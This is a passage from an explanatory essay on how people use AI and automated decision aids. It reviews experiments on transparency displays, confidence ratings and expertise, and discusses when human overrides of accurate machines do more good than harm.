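The tutors' average age was 22, and the lesson may have erased any advantage they had, so the study is weak evidence about people with decades of practice. It does show that a job title can be a poor predictor of skill at a particular task, so being a tutor would have been the wrong reason to show someone more evidence.

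Some experts use AI more carefully. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied experts in competitive question answering. They failed to benefit from the AI in 3.9% of opportunities, and it misled them in 1.7%. As with the tutors, the more common mistake was ignoring good advice.

People who consider themselves experts may also grow tired of advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI adviser for a series of personal finance decisions. The AI advised some participants on every decision and withheld advice from others on randomly chosen decisions. Participants who rated their own expertise highly accepted more of the advice they received when the AI withheld some, while those who rated it low tended to accept less.

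Self-rated experts who received advice every time accepted less of it as the experiment went on, even though it was always appropriate. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly comparing recommendations with their own judgement. Some experts may benefit more from fewer recommendations than from more evidence, which is consistent with the expertise reversal effect.

### Showing how an aid reached its advice

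In a series of Australian experiments, participants, mostly students, chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission. The right choice depended on each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and visibility to others, and on conditions along its route, such as rain. A map showed all of this, and an aid recommended one vehicle.

A fuller display added the aid's calculations, with a symbol for each condition the aid had taken into account. If the aid had overlooked rain on a route, the rain symbol was missing from its graph. The calculations were an accurate explanation that participants could check against the evidence on the map.

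In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested 131 students with an aid that was right 75% of the time. About half also saw ratings of the aid's confidence. Among those who did not, a fuller display raised acceptance of right advice from 85% to 91% and made correct decisions about a second faster. Their rejection of wrong advice hardly changed, at 72% and 73%.

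Showing operators more detail can offset their distrust of a less reliable aid and still leave them complacent about a more reliable one. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) compared an aid that was correct on 65% of missions with one that was correct on 90%. When the display gave less detail, participants used the less reliable aid's correct advice less often than the more reliable aid's. A more detailed display removed this difference. But even with the added detail, participants rejected only 65% of the more reliable aid's wrong recommendations, compared with 76% of the less reliable aid's.

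In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled six experiments that used this task. On average, the fuller display helped people accept correct advice, decide faster and tell correct advice from wrong, but it did not help them reject more of the wrong advice. This may be because people check the aid less when they can see its reasoning. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could accept a small penalty to check the aid with a calculator. Those who saw more of its reasoning checked less often, and their decisions were no more accurate.

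### Why other displays helped less

In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions. An aid advised them which way to turn and was right in 28 of 32 cases. In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid took account of the navigation rule that favours turning right to pass behind the other ship.

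Students followed 72% of the aid's correct turn advice, compared with 66% in an earlier study whose aid ignored the rule. The increase was largest for left turns, from 48% to 61%, presumably because students knew that the aid had accounted for the rule before advising against it. They also followed less of the aid's wrong advice, 68% compared with 85%.

The explanation may not have caused these improvements, because the aid had also changed and the researchers did not randomly assign students to the two studies. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the ships passed each other at safer distances.

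In the second experiment, half of the 56 students also saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation. This made no significant difference to how often they followed the recommendations or how safely they steered. The confidence ratings were misleading because they ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the aid was right 59% of the time on the hardest problems and every time on the easiest.

Better confidence ratings may not be enough to help operators tell right advice from wrong. In the uninhabited-vehicle experiment, "somewhat confident" advice was right 60% of the time and "highly confident" advice 90% of the time, and the students knew these figures. They accepted more of the highly confident advice, whether right or wrong, but were no better at telling which was which. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots did benefit from a confidence display, but that display was a continuously updated graph,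 and the pilots had a different task.

A display can also add persuasive detail without adding new evidence. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall judgement. Others also saw its separate judgements based on the car's photographs and its specifications.

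The separate judgements led participants to accept right advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but to reject wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). The effect appeared only when the two judgements agreed, and the AI was no more accurate in those cases. Both judgements came from the same model, so their agreement was weak evidence that the advice was right. Participants who knew more about cars were more likely to reject wrong advice, which lends some support to the idea that experts use evidence better.

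The experiments differ mainly in what their displays let people check. A student could find the vehicle aid's mistake by comparing its calculation with the map. In the ship study, the instructions described the aid in general and the ratings gave only a number. The car display added more verdicts. None of these could let people see what had gone wrong in a particular case.

The participants' skill relative to the machine also differed. Students choosing vehicles were right 82–84% of the time in practice without the aid, more often than an aid that was right 75% of the time. The tutors were right about 70% of the time without the AI, which was right 80% of the time. The students also got feedback after every mission, and Gegoff and colleagues told their students what kinds of mistake the aid could make. Although the students were novices by professional standards, those in the 75% experiment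 rejected more than twice the share of wrong advice that the tutors did.

### When overriding pays at the measured rates

The vehicle experiment with confidence ratings is a good test of the override condition because the same 67 students used advice that was right 60% of the time and advice that was right 90% of the time. The table applies their measured rates to 1,000 cases at each accuracy level and compares the students with someone who always follows the advice. It assumes equal losses and no penalty for delay.

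| Advice right | Display | Errors caught | Right advice overturned | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Sparser | 296 | 90 | +206 |
| 60% | Fuller | 300 | 66 | +234 |
| 90% | Sparser | 62 | 99 | −37 |
| 90% | Fuller | 67 | 63 | +4 |

When the AI was 60% accurate, students with either display did much better by using their own judgement than they would have by always following the AI. When it was 90% accurate, students with the sparser display would have done better to always follow it, and students with the fuller display did only as well as if they had.

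The more accurate the machine is, therefore, the more expertise a person needs for their overrides to do more good than harm. These students caught 67% of errors when they had the fuller display and highly confident advice. For someone who catches that share, the table shows the largest share of correct advice they can overturn before their overrides do more harm than good, and the discriminability this requires under the standard model.

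| Machine accuracy | Largest share of right advice overturned | Discriminability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.4% | 1.9 |
| 95% | 3.5% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 0.7% | 2.9 |

Catching more errors doesn't always make up for rejecting right advice. A person who rejects 7% of right advice does net harm once the machine is right more than about 93.5% of the time, even if they catch every error. These limits are looser when following wrong advice is worse than rejecting right advice. If it is ten times as bad, the person whose machine is right 99% of the time can reject nearly 7% of right advice and still break even.

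An organisation that upgrades its AI should measure its operators' performance again. Operators who improved on the old version may do worse than the new version, even though their skill has not changed. They may need to object less often, or only when the evidence is very strong.

Time pressure makes overriding harder to justify. With the fuller display, the students' net gain at 60% accuracy would offset a delay in every case, provided each delay did no more than 23% as much harm as a loss. At 90% accuracy, the gain would disappear if each delay did more than 0.4% as much harm as a loss.

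Hurrying also makes people's judgement worse. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants 12 seconds instead of 25 for the vehicle task, and participants used the aid less accurately. The fuller display still helped, but not enough to offset the shorter time. Research that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cite in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* found that an aid reduced the harm from time pressure, but people using it still did worse than the aid alone.

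A short deadline may affect experts less if they can recognise a pattern without working through it. The Danish ambulance staff needed about six seconds to read a clean heart trace, while a novice could not read one in a minute. When time is short, an expert's speed may be as good a reason as their accuracy to show them the evidence.

### Displays fixed by role

The simplest design gives everyone in a role the same display. It is easy to test, and operators always know what they will see. Victoria's results got worse after its paramedics gave up manual mode. That is consistent with the view that experts should have more control, but the switch changed much more than the display.

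A role is a rough guide to skill, as the tutors showed, and it doesn't reflect changes in skill. A novice whose display gives only directives gets no practice in reading the evidence, and so may never qualify for the fuller display. A nurse who last used a defibrillator three years ago keeps the same job title and the same screen. Hospitals could deal with both problems by training novices on recorded cases and requiring a recent test for access to manual mode.

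### Evidence on request

A layered display starts with the advice and lets the operator open the evidence behind it. The intensive-care clinicians in Bristol wanted something like this. A layered display avoids overloading operators, but they have to know when to look at the evidence.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested the idea with 161 students across two experiments. When students could choose whether to see the fuller vehicle display, they asked for it on 41% of missions, though 33 students never did. Students were no better at telling right advice from wrong when they chose the display than when the researchers chose it for them. In the first experiment, they asked for the fuller display more often when a mission looked difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money.

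It is sensible for operators to ask for evidence when a case looks hard, but this isn't enough, because the machine can also be wrong about cases that look easy. Overconfident novices will ask too seldom, and so may experts who haven't noticed that their skill has faded. Novices who do ask can learn from the evidence, which they can't do if the display only ever shows directives. A record of requests would let a supervisor see who has stopped looking at the evidence, although an expert may have good reason not to look at it in routine cases.

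### Evidence before the recommendation

The AI can also show the evidence first and hold back its advice until the operator has made a provisional judgement. This makes operators less likely to follow bad advice, but it also makes their own mistakes harder to correct. Trauma clinicians who answered before the recommendation appeared rarely switched from a correct answer to a wrong recommendation, but when their own answer was wrong, they usually didn't accept the correction.

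Novices may still need the recommendation. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues gave some participants the vehicle information without a recommendation. These participants seemed to examine the information more closely, but extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it.

The main advantage of this design is that it measures unaided skill during ordinary work. A hospital that compares each doctor's first answer with the eventual diagnosis can identify senior doctors whose reading has slipped and junior doctors who are better than expected. Novices also get practice, though Gajos and Mamykina's results suggest that answering first teaches them little unless they also study their mistakes. The extra step takes time, so the design suits scans that can wait an hour but not collision warnings.

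### Displays that adapt to measured skill

With an adaptive display, the amount of evidence each operator sees would depend on their measured performance rather than their job title. The organisation would record how often each operator catches the AI's errors and how often they override its correct advice, then show more evidence to those whose overrides do more good than harm.

The measurements would be slow to collect from ordinary work. If the machine is right 95% of the time, an operator has to handle about 400 cases to encounter 20 errors, which would still give only a rough estimate. The organisation could get an answer sooner by planting errors, and it would need to repeat the test to detect fading skill.

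Software that responds to the operator's behaviour has not yet shown much benefit. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants doing the vehicle task were prompted to slow down and check the display whenever their trust in the aid was inappropriate. The prompts did not make their use of the aid more accurate. A display that changed the evidence it showed might do better, but a novice with a low score would see less evidence, get less practice and keep the low score. An expert whose skill had begun to fade would also lose the practice that might restore it.

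To avoid the trap, operators who score low could train on past cases with all the evidence visible, while their live display stays simple until they improve. The live display should also rarely change. When Tatasciore and colleagues switched between sparser and fuller displays from mission to mission, the fuller display no longer improved students' ability to tell right advice from wrong. They suspect the mixing stopped students from developing a routine for using it. An operator who finds a different screen in each emergency would have the same difficulty and less time to recover from it.
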